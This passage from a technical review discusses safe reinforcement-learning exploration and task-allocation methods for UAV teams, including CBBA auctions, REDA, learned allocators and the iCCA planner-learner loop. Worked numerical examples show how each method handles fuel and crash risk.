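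The MIT experiments used a single learner for the whole team. On each step, it has a 10% chance of exploring, in which case it picks both UAVs' destinations at random. Both UAVs therefore act randomly on the same 10% of steps. With two independent learners exploring at the same rate, both UAVs would act randomly on only 1% of steps. A single learner is therefore worse for an owner who could replace one aircraft but not two.

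Exploration by one UAV also spoils what its team-mates learn. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat call this problem "alter-exploration" and list it among the reasons independent learners fail to coordinate (*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). For example, one UAV may be correctly waiting at a target when the other makes a random move and runs out of fuel. If the whole team shares the 800-point penalty, the first UAV lowers the value of waiting in its table, although waiting did not cause the crash.

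### What safe-exploration methods need to know

García and Fernández (2015) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can't avoid every disaster in a high-risk environment using only its own experience, because it would have to visit a bad state before it could label that state as bad. The learner therefore needs outside knowledge to stay safe while it learns. Theoretical work supplies this knowledge as assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) classifies such work by what it assumes, for example that the learner knows the safety constraint in advance or always has a safe fallback action.

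A worst-case policy maximises the lowest possible return. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst return of 44, while another always gets 310 (leaving out a later reward that is the same for both). Giving up one point of expected return to avoid a possible loss of 266 is sensible. But in UAV 7-2, four of the five rewards are uncertain, so their worst-case value is zero. A worst-case policy would collect the certain 200 points, and visiting the rest would not raise its worst-case return.

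This criterion doesn't prevent crashes during training either. One worst-case learner, Q̂-learning, lowers a value estimate whenever it observes a worse outcome than before and never raises it again, so it still has to observe a crash to learn from it. The survey cites a test on a windy cliff in which Q̂-learning's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. A softer version, which weights the best and worst next actions equally, was about as pessimistic, although it sometimes reached the goal.

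**Bounded failure probability.** A bound on the probability of failure is less restrictive, but someone has to estimate that probability. García and Fernández point out that one well-known method learns it from repeated visits to error states, such as helicopter crashes. Measuring a crash rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 missions and so about 90 crashes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes fewer missions if the policy is very safe, since 59 in a row without a crash are enough. But both figures apply to one fixed policy, and a learner keeps changing its policy. Geramifard and colleagues reject these methods for learning in flight because the methods guarantee nothing before the learning phase.

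A teacher can be a person or a simple controller, and doesn't have to be an expert. In the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, the winning entry in the helicopter hovering task started from copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them. Other researchers recorded demonstrations, learned a model of the helicopter from them, and computed a policy offline. Such a policy can do better than the teacher, but the demonstrations limit how good it can be and give it no guidance in states the teacher never visited.

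A learner can ask for help when it reaches such a state. García and Fernández's method compares the current state with those the learner has already visited safely and calls the teacher when the distance exceeds a threshold. They concede that this may be too late. When the UAV has two units of fuel left and three edges to fly, the teacher takes over because the state is unfamiliar, but it has no good action to offer. In their later version, the learner becomes gradually more likely to call the teacher as the state becomes less familiar. For fuel, measuring the distance to the point of no return would be better than measuring the distance to familiar states.

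**Keeping return possible.** Moldovan and Abbeel base safety on this idea directly. In their definition, an exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ would bring the vehicle home with probability at least $\delta$ when the operator recalls it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{home is reached from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big]\ge\delta.$$

$S_T$ is the state at the time of recall, and $\beta$ is the belief about which model $P$ of the world is true. The definition applies to policies rather than states because a UAV's safety also depends on what it does next. For example, a UAV two edges from home with two units of fuel is safe if it heads back immediately but lost if it waits one step.

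The same return policy has to work across all the models that might be true. Suppose a UAV has two corridors home, one of which is closed, and only enough fuel to try one. If each is equally likely to be closed, the UAV has a 50% chance of getting home, even though one corridor is open.

Averaging the models hides this kind of risk. Suppose the only edge home is either always open or always blocked, with equal probability, and the UAV has fuel for three attempts. An averaged model gives each attempt a separate 50% chance, so it predicts a safe return 87.5% of the time. The true probability is 50%, because a blocked edge stays blocked. Moldovan and Abbeel make this criticism of the MIT group's 2011 paper because its risk check uses the best estimate of the transition probabilities without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

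Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In their grid examples, this condition doubles the estimated risk, so a route home with a 20% chance of being blocked counts as having a 40% chance of failure.

The test used simulated Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score was how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

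| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck, so it learned the least. A 0.98 requirement based on the averaged model did as badly. This is good evidence that caution can speed up exploration when there is only one vehicle, though it comes from one piece of terrain. The advantage would shrink if a new vehicle replaced each one that got stuck, as happens in simulated training.

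Unlike a rover, a drone also uses up the energy it needs to return while it waits. The useful variant for drones, which the paper mentions only briefly, requires that return be possible within a set number of steps. The algorithm also reapplies $\delta$ each time it replans, after every step, so a level of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of surviving the mission.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) covers a different case, in which the learner doesn't know in advance which actions are safe. The learner starts with a small set of actions known to be safe and extends it by trying only actions it can already show to be safe. A drone, for example, might start with short flights near the base. The method requires the outcome of every action to be certain, so it doesn't apply in wind.

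**A conservative policy as a fallback.** Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine several of these ideas in a method called SOOPER. It begins with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or old flight data, and gives control back to that policy whenever

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come} \ge d.$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 20 seconds in a buffer zone around closed airspace, and the UAV has already spent 12 seconds there. Ignoring discounting, the learner may take an action if, by a pessimistic estimate, that action followed by the cautious policy would add less than 8 seconds. If the estimate is 9 seconds, the cautious policy takes over. The learner does its riskier exploration in a learned model of the world, where a simulated flight ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over.

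Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, and they report safe learning on real hardware. The proof assumes that cost varies smoothly with the state. This fits a cost for time spent in a buffer zone, but not a crash cost that jumps from 0 to 1 between neighboring positions. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is already safe. The wind-blind planner in GridWorld-1 would not meet this assumption because it loses the UAV in most missions.

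### Methods that seek risk on purpose

Much research on teams of learners instead encourages optimistic exploration, because agents can otherwise learn to avoid tasks that require cooperation. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in which two predators get 10 points for catching prey together, but one that catches it alone loses 2 points. Predators that explore separately mostly experience the penalty and learn to keep away from the prey. A drone team has the same problem if a target needs two drones at once.

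One solution is to make all the agents optimistic at the same time. Each agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for every action. Early in training, it ranks actions by the average of the top quarter of that distribution, then gradually includes the rest. In a one-step game with a best possible return of 8, agents using ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration settled at 5, while agents that used only the top quarter reached 8 more often.

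This optimism would be reckless with real aircraft. Suppose an action earns 100 points 90% of the time, but crashes the UAV and loses 800 points the other 10%. Its average return is only 10 points, so a certain 60 points is far better. But an optimistic learner that ranks actions by the top quarter of their outcomes prefers the risky action, because those outcomes are all worth 100. This ranking ignores any crash with a probability below 75%. Because every agent is equally optimistic, the whole team also takes its risks at the same time. Neither problem matters in a simulator, where finding out that two UAVs must cooperate may be well worth thousands of crashes.

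### What training in a simulator leaves

Training in a simulator makes exploration almost harmless, since a crash only uses computing time, but it doesn't protect against risks that the simulator leaves out. For example, if moves never fail in the simulator, a learner can discover that four units of fuel are exactly enough for two edges out and two back. If real moves fail 5% of the time, that flight loses the UAV in 19% of missions, and more training in the same simulator would never reveal this risk.

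*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the simulator during training by adding noise, delays and missing data, and puts a safety filter on the commands in flight. Peng and colleagues also add a check in flight, because air resistance and radio interference missing from the simulator can lead a trained policy to act unsafely. If the check predicts a violation, the UAV hovers and stops transmitting. This response suits collision avoidance, but hovering burns fuel, so it would worsen a fuel shortage.

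Peng and colleagues do not need to keep training the policy in flight. If a team does continue training in flight, all the risks of exploration return, including the 81% chance of at least one random action in an eight-step mission with two UAVs. The designer then has to lower the exploration rate or check each action before a UAV takes it.

A good success rate in the simulator is not enough to justify moving on to real aircraft, because a policy can reach it by taking risks. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) move their simulated UAVs on to harder mazes only when the team's success rate is high enough and its collision rate is below a ceiling. The same two conditions would make sense before a first real flight.

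### Counting violations during training

Testing only the finished policy doesn't show how often the agent violated safety limits while learning. Several papers from 2026 report these violations. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. With a shield, which blocks actions that a model rates as too risky, the agent earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training, which the reward alone would not have shown. The shield is calculated before training, so its protection depends on the model used to calculate it.

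*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the point in training by which 90% of violations have happened, and finds that they become much rarer in the later stages. This would favour training a drone team in a simulator early on and in flight only later. The paper also finds that narrower safe regions lead to more violations during training, so an operator who tightens a limit should expect the count to rise at first.

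*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) counts violations during exploration separately from those afterwards. On Martian terrain, its method had none in either phase, while an earlier method had one during exploration. A difference of one is too small to show which is safer. The new method had a larger advantage in coverage, certifying 1,979 states as safe compared with the earlier method's 674.

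The most useful measure for estimating losses comes from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark that records how far a learner exceeds its safety budget, averaged over all of training and given as a fraction of that budget. On five of eight tasks, the learner P3O learned faster than both of the Lagrangian learners it was compared with, which adjust a penalty as they learn. But P3O also exceeded its budget by the most on all but one task, and on one of those its average excess was larger than the budget.

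If a drone team has a crash budget of 5% of missions, exceeding it by an average of 100% would mean that about 10% of training missions end in a crash, or 1,000 crashed aircraft in 10,000 missions. A perfect score of zero means only that the learner stayed within its budget, which still allows 500 crashed aircraft.

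## Choosing how tasks are assigned: auctions, learned values and learned policies

The number of aircraft a team could lose during training also depends on how much of the task assignment the designer leaves to the learner. An auction such as CBBA involves no learning, so it needs no exploration. A learner can estimate the value of giving each task to each UAV and leave the matching to a solver, or it can assign the tasks itself. Leaving more of the decision to the learner lets it account for effects that an auction ignores, but makes the team's behavior harder to predict.

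### How CBBA reaches agreement

CBBA assigns tasks without a central auctioneer. Each UAV makes an ordered list of tasks, called its bundle, and exchanges bids with the UAVs it can reach by radio until no task is assigned to more than one UAV.

In a simple example, two UAVs start on a straight road, A at kilometre 0 and B at kilometre 10, and each flies one kilometre per minute. They have three tasks: an orchard at kilometre 2 worth 100 points, a bridge at kilometre 4 worth 200, and a tower at kilometre 12 worth 100. A task loses 10% of its remaining value every minute until a UAV arrives, and each UAV can take at most two tasks.

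To build its bundle, a UAV tries each task at every position in its route and takes the task that would increase its total score most. It then repeats the calculation with that task in the bundle.

A starts with the bridge, which it can reach in four minutes for $200 \times 0.9^4 = 131$ points. The orchard is on the way, so it adds 81 points without delaying the bridge. B also starts with the bridge, which is six minutes away and worth 106 points. Its second choice is the tower, two minutes away in the opposite direction. Going there first would earn 81 points but delay the bridge by four minutes, which would reduce the bridge's value by 37 points, so the tower adds only 44.

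| Task | A's bid | B's first bid | B's second bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 131 | 106 | none |
| Orchard | 81 | none | none |
| Tower | none | 44 | 81 |

The UAVs then send each other two lists, the highest known bid for each task and the UAV that made it. B has lost the bridge, so it drops that task and also the tower, because its bid of 44 for the tower assumed a route that included the bridge. When B rebuilds its bundle, it cannot beat A's bids for the bridge and the orchard, so it takes the tower, which is now worth 81. The next exchange shows no conflict and the auction ends. The plan scores 293 points, the most possible here, because the nearest UAV reaches each task without a detour.

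*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) proves that CBBA always reaches a conflict-free assignment if the scores have diminishing marginal gain, meaning that adding one task to a bundle never makes another task worth more. The tower's score meets this condition, because the tower is worth 81 points alone and 44 once the bridge is in the bundle.

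Subtracting fuel costs from the score can break this condition. Suppose two neighboring sites are worth 100 points each, and a round trip to either uses 90 points of fuel. Either site alone is then worth 10. Once a UAV has one site in its bundle, adding the other takes only 2 more points of fuel, so the second site's value rises from 10 to 98. When bids can rise like this, the proof no longer applies, and UAVs may keep taking tasks from each other. Redding and colleagues used an extended version of CBBA that handles time windows, different types of UAV and fuel costs while still converging.

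They also give a limit on the number of rounds:

$$\max\{N_t,\; L_t N_a\} \times D,$$

where $N_t$ is the number of tasks, $L_t$ the most tasks one UAV can take, $N_a$ the number of UAVs, and $D$ the largest number of radio hops between any two of them. Ten UAVs that can each take five of 30 tasks need at most 50 rounds if every UAV can reach every other directly. If they can only pass messages along a chain, the limit is 450.

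CBBA guarantees a total score of at least half the best possible. The score can come close to this limit with only two tasks and two UAVs, A and B, that can take one task each. A would earn 100 points from the first task and 99 from the second, while B would earn 99 from the first and nothing from the second. A outbids B for the first task, and the team gets 100 points. If A had taken the second task and B the first, the team would have got 198.

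The UAVs do not need to agree about the state of the world, because they only compare bids. If B wrongly places the bridge at kilometre 7, it bids 146 points and beats A's 131. B then gets the bridge and the tower, and A gets only the orchard. The assignment is still free of conflicts, but it earns 210 points instead of 293.

Standard CBBA also treats tasks as independent, though in many missions they depend on each other. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend it to tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, the team does another task. A UAV can bid on such a task optimistically, before any UAV has taken the other task, or pessimistically, only after one has. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, presents a version that quickly assigns tasks that appear during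 the auction, without reopening the whole assignment.

### What an average leaves out

CBBA's guarantee compares a plan with the best plan in the same model. If the model leaves something out, even that best plan can be poor. CBBA works with average rewards, as in UAV 7-2, so an 80% chance of winning 100 points counts the same as a certain 80 points.

Suppose a UAV has one spare unit of fuel and can fly either to this uncertain target, where one try earns 80 points on average, or to another target that gives a certain 85. CBBA picks the certain target because 85 is more than 80. But at the uncertain target, the UAV could use its spare fuel to wait and try again after a miss. After subtracting one point for fuel, this second try adds $0.2 \times (80 - 1) = 15.8$ points on average, so the uncertain target is worth 95.8. Rerunning the auction would come too late, because the UAV would already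 be on its way to the certain target.

Averaging fuel use is more dangerous, since it can lead to the loss of an aircraft. A planner can avoid this without learning by using the spread of possible fuel needs. PRO-SPECT, the planner by Fowler and colleagues that divides a mission's risk among flights, uses the spread of possible flight times, and the same calculation works for fuel.

Suppose a round trip has three legs, each needing two units of fuel on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If fuel use on each leg is independent, the trip needs six units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the total is normally distributed, a UAV carrying seven units has a 12% chance of running out, while one carrying eight has a 1% chance. A planner that used only the average would accept either UAV and probably choose the closer one. With a risk limit of 5%, only the UAV with eight units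 qualifies.

This check can be set up without losing any aircraft, but someone has to supply the standard deviation. If strong wind makes the true standard deviation 1 unit per leg, the UAV with eight units also has a 12% chance of running out. The planner would keep allowing that risk because it has no way to correct the estimate.

### Learning what an assignment is worth later

An assignment also changes what the UAVs can do afterwards. A UAV that flies to a distant target has less fuel for its next task, and a score for the current task alone does not include this effect. *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2024) presents REDA, a method that learns the long-run value of each possible pairing. A solver then uses these values to choose the assignment.

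For UAV $i$ and task $j$, REDA estimates $Q_{ij}$, the total reward the UAV will collect if it does this task now and the whole team follows its policy afterwards. The solver then chooses the assignment with the highest total:

$$\max_x \sum_{i}\sum_{j} Q_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if UAV $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each UAV gets exactly one task, and no two UAVs share a task. Solving this for a single step is fast even for large teams, but planning a sequence of assignments is NP-hard except in trivial cases, so REDA learns the later rewards.

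In the following example both UAVs would gain most from inspecting the dam, but only one of them can have it.

| UAV | Dam, reward now | Farm, reward now | Dam, long-run value | Farm, long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 160 | 100 |
| B | 95 | 40 | 180 | 150 |

If the solver uses only the immediate rewards, it sends A to the farm and B to the dam, for 90 + 95 = 185 points, compared with 140 for the other assignment. But the farm is a long flight for A, which could earn only 10 more points afterwards, compared with 60 more after the dam. With the long-run values, the solver sends A to the dam and B to the farm, even though B's value for the dam is higher than A's, because 160 + 150 = 310 is more than 100 + 180 = 280.

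REDA updates these values much as Sarsa does. After each step, it moves UAV $i$'s value toward

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(o_i', x_i'),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that UAV earned, $o_i'$ is what it observes next, and $x_i'$ is the task that the solver would give it next. The last term matters in a team. If each UAV simply assumed that it would get its best next task, several of them would count on the same reward.

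Training starts from the solver's greedy assignments. With probability $\varepsilon$, which falls to zero during training, the solver uses the immediate rewards instead of the learned values. This gives the learner reasonable assignments to start from. Random assignments would mostly be poor, and even ten UAVs and 15 tasks allow about 11 billion possible assignments.

On the remaining steps, REDA explores by adding random noise to every $Q_{ij}$ before the solver runs. The noise grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the average size of the values, so it doesn't need retuning when the rewards change. In the example, the average value is 147.5, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives noise of $2 \times 147.5 \times 0.1 = 29.5$ points. If this is the standard deviation, the noise makes the solver choose the other assignment about 31% of the time. The solver tries assignments with almost equal totals much more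 often than clearly bad ones.

Holder and colleagues first tested whether this prevents selfish choices. In a small game with three agents and three tasks, the first agent's choice determines which rewards are available at the next step. If every agent takes a task worth 2 points at each of ten steps, the team earns the maximum of 60. The first agent can get 3 points per step by taking a different task, but its team-mates then get only 0.1 each per step from the second step on, and the team earns about 38.

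IQL and IPPO, in which agents learn independently, both settled on the selfish choice. COMA, which estimates each agent's contribution to a shared reward, avoided that choice but assigned two agents to the same task. REDA came close to the maximum as soon as exploration stopped.

The large test used a simulation of 324 satellites and 450 tasks, which represented internet users on the ground. Limited battery charge made the problem hard. A full battery lasted for five steps of work, and each step of work took two steps to recharge, so a satellite could work for little more than a third of the 100 steps. A satellite whose battery ran out earned nothing for the rest of the run.

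REDA had no conflicting assignments and kept the satellites powered. IQL and IPPO also managed the batteries but often sent several satellites to the same task. HAAL, a planner that looks a few steps ahead, kept its assignments steady but drained the batteries well before the end.

Holder and colleagues report that REDA outperformed the other methods by 20 to 50%, but the comparison has gaps. They list COMA among the methods it beat, but did not run COMA in the satellite test because its central critic would have had to value every possible joint assignment. The averages come from five runs per method. HAAL might also have done much better with a simple rule to stop work when the battery is low, which would have made the benefit of learning look smaller. The result is good evidence for combining learned values with a solver when energy must be conserved, but only for simulated satellites.

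### A valid assignment can still lose a UAV

REDA's solver guarantees only that each UAV has one task and that no two UAVs share one. An assignment can meet both conditions and still be unsafe to fly. If UAV A has four units of fuel and the trip to the dam and back takes five, the solver will still send it there as long as the learned value is high enough.

The learned value might eventually fall, but only after A has run out of fuel on that trip in training. The convergence proof for REDA's values assumes that every combination of observation and task occurs infinitely often. For a drone team, this would include every combination that ends in a crash. The simulated satellites lost only future rewards when their batteries went flat, because a satellite stays in orbit without power.

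A designer can instead remove unsafe pairs before the solver runs, for example by giving them a very large negative value. Each UAV then needs a safe option that is always available, because the solver has to assign it something. "Return to base" would be the natural choice, with one copy for each UAV so that they can all return at once. Removing unsafe pairs requires a fuel check separate from the learned values, and the check has to run after the exploration noise is added, or the noise could bring an unsafe pair back.

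REDA also requires that the team's reward be the sum of what each UAV earns from its own task. Holder and colleagues note that this requirement isn't met when satellite beams interfere with each other. It isn't met in UAV 7-2 either, where two UAVs at the same target have a better chance of winning the reward than one. As presented, the method can't assign two UAVs to the same task, so it can't plan for a load that takes two drones to lift.

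### A learned policy for tasks that need several UAVs

*Distributed Task Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous UAVs Based on Reinforcement Learning* (*Drones*, 2026) covers tasks that need several UAVs at once. Each UAV has skills such as reconnaissance, relaying messages or delivery, and a task starts only when the UAVs at the site together have all the skills it requires. Each UAV uses a neural network, not a solver, to choose its next task or decide to return to base, and then broadcasts its choice to the others.

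The network uses attention to weigh how relevant each task and team-mate is to the current decision, so it can handle any number of UAVs and tasks without changing its structure. A memory component takes account of the last six steps. The reward comes only at the end of the mission and is higher if the team finishes early and sends no task more skills than it needs.

In early training, the UAVs tended to start too many tasks at once. A reconnaissance drone might wait at one site for a delivery drone, while the delivery drone waited at another site for a reconnaissance drone. Neither task could start, and the training mission ended in failure. The remedy is a timeout that each UAV sets for itself:

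$$\tau_i = 1.5\,d_i + 1.2\,(k-1)\,t_{\text{hist}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the flight time to the site, $k$ is the number of UAVs the task needs, and $t_{\text{hist}}$ is the average time that teams have taken to gather for such a task. A UAV four minutes from a task that needs three UAVs, with an average gathering time of two minutes, waits until $6 + 4.8 = 10.8$ minutes after it chose the task. If the team is still incomplete, the UAV receives a small penalty and chooses again. The others are then left without a partner, so they soon time out too and the deadlock ends.

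The test used four groups of 50 random missions that had not appeared in training. The learned policy completed every task in every group. The best of the other methods, the Hungarian algorithm, completed at most 96%, and CBBA completed 85 to 90%. The policy finished in about 25 to 30 time units, compared with 94 to 125 for CBBA. However, standard CBBA gives each task to a single UAV and these tasks need teams, so its results here are weak evidence about auctions in general.

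In a separate experiment, a version without the timeout also completed every task but took up to 62% longer, so the timeout seems to affect speed more than completion. The success rate is more sensitive to the reward. It fell from 100% to 82% when the weight on wasted skills rose from 10 to 15, so a new user might have to retune that weight to get a perfect score.

"Success" here means completing tasks, not returning the aircraft with fuel to spare. The model assumes that every battery is large enough for any assignment, and it has no separation limit. The test used a flat map and no real flights. In the timeout example, a UAV could hover at the site for almost seven minutes, and nothing in the model would stop it from waiting until it could no longer return.

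### Learned proposals with a rule for accepting them

*Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a learner for only part of the assignment. Delivery UAVs form coalitions, which are groups that share a task, and one UAV can divide its payload among several coalitions. In one simulated mission, a 60-kilogram pickup appears and the four UAVs can carry 30, 10, 10 and 10 kilograms, so losing any of them would leave the task incomplete.

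The UAVs take turns in random order. On each turn, a pre-trained policy proposes a task for the UAV to add, or to drop if the UAV already has it. The UAV makes the change only if the total cost falls. A list of earlier assignments prevents the team from cycling through the same ones.

Because every change has to lower the cost and there are finitely many possible assignments, the process always stops. When it does, no UAV can lower the cost by changing only its own tasks, but a better assignment may still exist. In the dam and farm example with immediate rewards, a team that starts with A at the dam and B at the farm earns 140 points. Swapping them would earn 185, but both UAVs would have to change at once, so a rule that changes one UAV at a time could stop at 140.

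Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 random missions across four team sizes, measuring a cost that combines undelivered payload, delay, energy and range violations. With 32 UAVs and 80 tasks, the average cost was 39.76% lower for the learned policy than for hand-written rules in the same kind of coalition method. This is a fairly direct test of what learning adds, because the coalition process is otherwise similar. But a lower combined cost doesn't show that fewer UAVs exceeded their range.

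The method uses a mask to remove any task that would take a UAV beyond its range or that the UAV would reach too late, so the policy can't propose it. The cost function also penalizes exceeding the range, but only slightly. With the weights used in the simulations, leaving a task completely undelivered adds 100 points, while completing a task beyond range adds 1 point for a heavy UAV and 0.25 for a light one. A planner that relied on this penalty would sacrifice a drone for almost any delivery, so the mask has to keep UAVs within their range.

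The penalty formula also counts distance only up to the end of each task. A UAV with a range of 30 kilometres could finish its last task after 28 kilometres, five kilometres from the nearest depot, and incur no penalty. Its route must end at a depot, and depots only reload cargo, so the UAV would need a range of 33 kilometres to complete the route. Anyone who adopts this method should check that the mask counts the flight back to the depot.

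Zhou and colleagues also flew four small Crazyflie drones in a space four metres square and two metres high. New tasks appeared after five and ten seconds, and each time a ground computer reassigned the tasks and sent new paths while the drones were flying. The drones stayed at least 10 centimetres apart. These flights show that the method can reassign tasks quickly enough for a small team in the air, which has not yet been shown for the learned allocator. They are weaker evidence about range and payload, because the drones were identical and the researchers only imitated differences by setting different speeds and turning circles.

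### Which method to choose

| Method | Fuel or range limit | Separation limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBBA, as Redding and colleagues used it | No bids on task sequences that need more fuel than the UAV has | None in the assignment | Simulated UAVs |
| REDA | No reward after the battery runs out | None | Simulated satellites |
| Learned allocator in *Drones* | None | None | Simulated UAVs on a flat map |
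| Learned proposals with coalitions | Mask, plus a small penalty | None in the assignment, 10 cm in the flown paths | Simulation and four indoor drones |

None of these methods accounts for separation between UAVs when assigning tasks, so flight control has to maintain it. Task assignment should account for fuel limits, and CBBA and the mask both do this by blocking tasks beyond a UAV's range before the UAV accepts them. A designer would have to add a fuel check to REDA and the learned allocator before using them with real drones.

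Neither approach is clearly faster. CBBA needs several rounds of messages, which can be slow on a poor radio network. A trained neural network makes each choice in a single pass, but it must first be trained, which took 12 to 24 hours per run for REDA on the satellites. Better decisions can also take more computation in flight. When the learned allocator compared 20 random candidates for each choice instead of taking the most likely one, missions became 10.5% shorter, but each choice took almost 50 times as long.

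CBBA has the strongest guarantees, since its assignments are conflict-free and achieve at least half the best possible score. The coalition method is guaranteed to stop at an assignment that no single UAV can improve. REDA's solver prevents conflicts, but the assignment's quality depends on the learned values. The learned allocator is supported only by test results. None of these guarantees limits the crash rate.

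CBBA can plan an unfamiliar mission as soon as someone supplies the tasks, flight times and rewards, although its plan is only as good as those inputs. A learned policy might do badly on a mission unlike those it trained on. The network in *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous UAVs Based on Reinforcement Learning* accepts teams of any size, but that doesn't guarantee good assignments. In the paper's tests, varying UAV properties such as speed and payload by up to 50% reduced task success to 80%, a loss that would matter more for medical deliveries than for a survey.

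The last consideration is whether the method can supply a fallback plan from any state the team might reach. CBBA can, because a UAV can rerun it with its current position, remaining fuel and unfinished tasks. It therefore suits a learner that takes the team into unplanned states, and the MIT group uses it this way in iCCA. REDA's solver can also assign tasks at any time using immediate rewards instead of learned values, but that assignment ignores how long the battery has to last. A learned policy always gives an action too, but in states unlike those it was trained on, that action may be as unreliable as the one it is supposed to replace.

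CBBA can provide a safe fallback only while the UAV has enough fuel to get home, and CBBA's fuel rule has to include that flight. The system therefore has to check a learner's proposal before the UAV acts on it, while the fallback is still safe.

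## Joining a planner to a learner and checking each action for risk

iCCA performs this check at every step. The planner and the learner each choose an action for the whole team, and a third component estimates the risk of the learner's choice before any UAV acts on it. If the risk is too high, the UAVs carry out the planner's action.

### The parts of iCCA

The planner takes a mission model and returns an action for any team state. For the UAV missions, the planner is CBBA, rerun at every step. In the 2010 experiments, a UAV could not bid on tasks that needed more fuel than it had. For the 2011 experiments, Geramifard and colleagues also ruled out task sequences that would leave a UAV without enough fuel to return to base.

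The learner is either actor-critic or Sarsa. Any reinforcement-learning method would work in principle, but Geramifard and colleagues advise against computationally heavy ones because the UAVs need decisions quickly.

The risk check uses the same mission model as the planner. The designer therefore only has to supply one model, but any error in it affects both. If the model leaves out wind, the planner can pick a route that is dangerous in wind, and the check will not flag it.

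The planner gives the learner a reasonable policy to start from and supplies a fallback plan when the risk check rejects a proposed action. The MIT group built two control loops for a fixed mission model, one for each learner. The loops differ mainly in how the learner starts.

### Starting from the plan: the actor-critic loop

Redding and colleagues wrote the plan into the actor's preference table by setting the preference for each of CBBA's actions to 100. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1 and all other preferences at 0, the actor would deviate from the plan with a probability of about $48e^{-100}$, or 2 in $10^{42}$, even if all 48 other joint actions were available. The actor therefore follows the plan at first, wherever there is one.

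In the 2011 version, the preferences cover only the path the planner expects the team to take. The plan has no branch for a miss, so after a miss all preferences are zero and the actor picks actions at random. Much of the early exploration probably happens after misses, and only the risk check makes it safe.

At each step the loop does the following:

1. The planner chooses an action for the current state.
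2. The actor chooses one according to its preferences.
3. The risk check tests the actor's action.
4. If the action passes, the UAVs carry it out. If it fails, the loop lowers the actor's preference for it by a fixed amount, and the UAVs carry out the planner's action.
5. The critic and the actor update their tables using the action that the UAVs actually took.

The reduction in step 4 was also 100 in the 2010 experiments, so a single rejection almost permanently removes an action from that state. Redding and colleagues call this reduction a "virtual reward". It lets the learner learn to avoid a crash without experiencing one, whereas Sarsa on its own needed three crashes to give up a fatal move in the earlier example.

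The order of the two operations in step 4 matters. The pseudocode in the longer iCCA paper by Geramifard and colleagues replaces the rejected action with the planner's before lowering the preference for the current action. Following it literally would therefore lower the preference for the planner's action instead of the rejected one. The accompanying text describes the intended behaviour correctly, and the 2011 pseudocode has the right order.

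### Taking over state by state: the Sarsa loop

Sarsa has no preference table to fill in, so its loop lets the planner fly first and hands over gradually:

1. The planner chooses an action $a$ for the current state $s$.
2. The loop looks up $n(s,a)$, the number of times the team has already taken this action in this state on the planner's advice.
3. With probability $\min(1,\, n(s,a)/K)$, the learner proposes an action of its own.
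4. If that proposal passes the risk check, the UAVs carry it out. Otherwise they carry out the planner's action.
5. If they took the planner's action, $n(s,a)$ goes up by one.
6. The learner updates its table using the action taken.

$K$ controls how quickly the learner takes over decisions from the planner, and the researchers tried values of 10, 20 and 50. With $K = 10$, the planner decides alone on the first visit to a state, and after five planner actions there, the learner proposes an action half the time. The number of planner actions rises more slowly as the learner makes more of the decisions. If every proposal passes the check, the learner fully takes over a state after about 29 visits on average for $K = 10$ and 225 for $K = 50$.

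Every mission begins in the same state, which reaches that number quickly, so the learner soon controls take-off. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or about 10,000 missions of ten steps. With $K = 50$, a state that occurs in fewer than one mission in 44 would typically still be partly under the planner's control at the end of training. This seems sensible, since the learner has the least data on rare states.

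Geramifard and colleagues took the idea of counting visits from R-MAX, an exploration method that encourages a learner to try unfamiliar moves by adding a bonus to them. In iCCA, they use the count for the opposite purpose, leaving the planner in charge when a move is unfamiliar.

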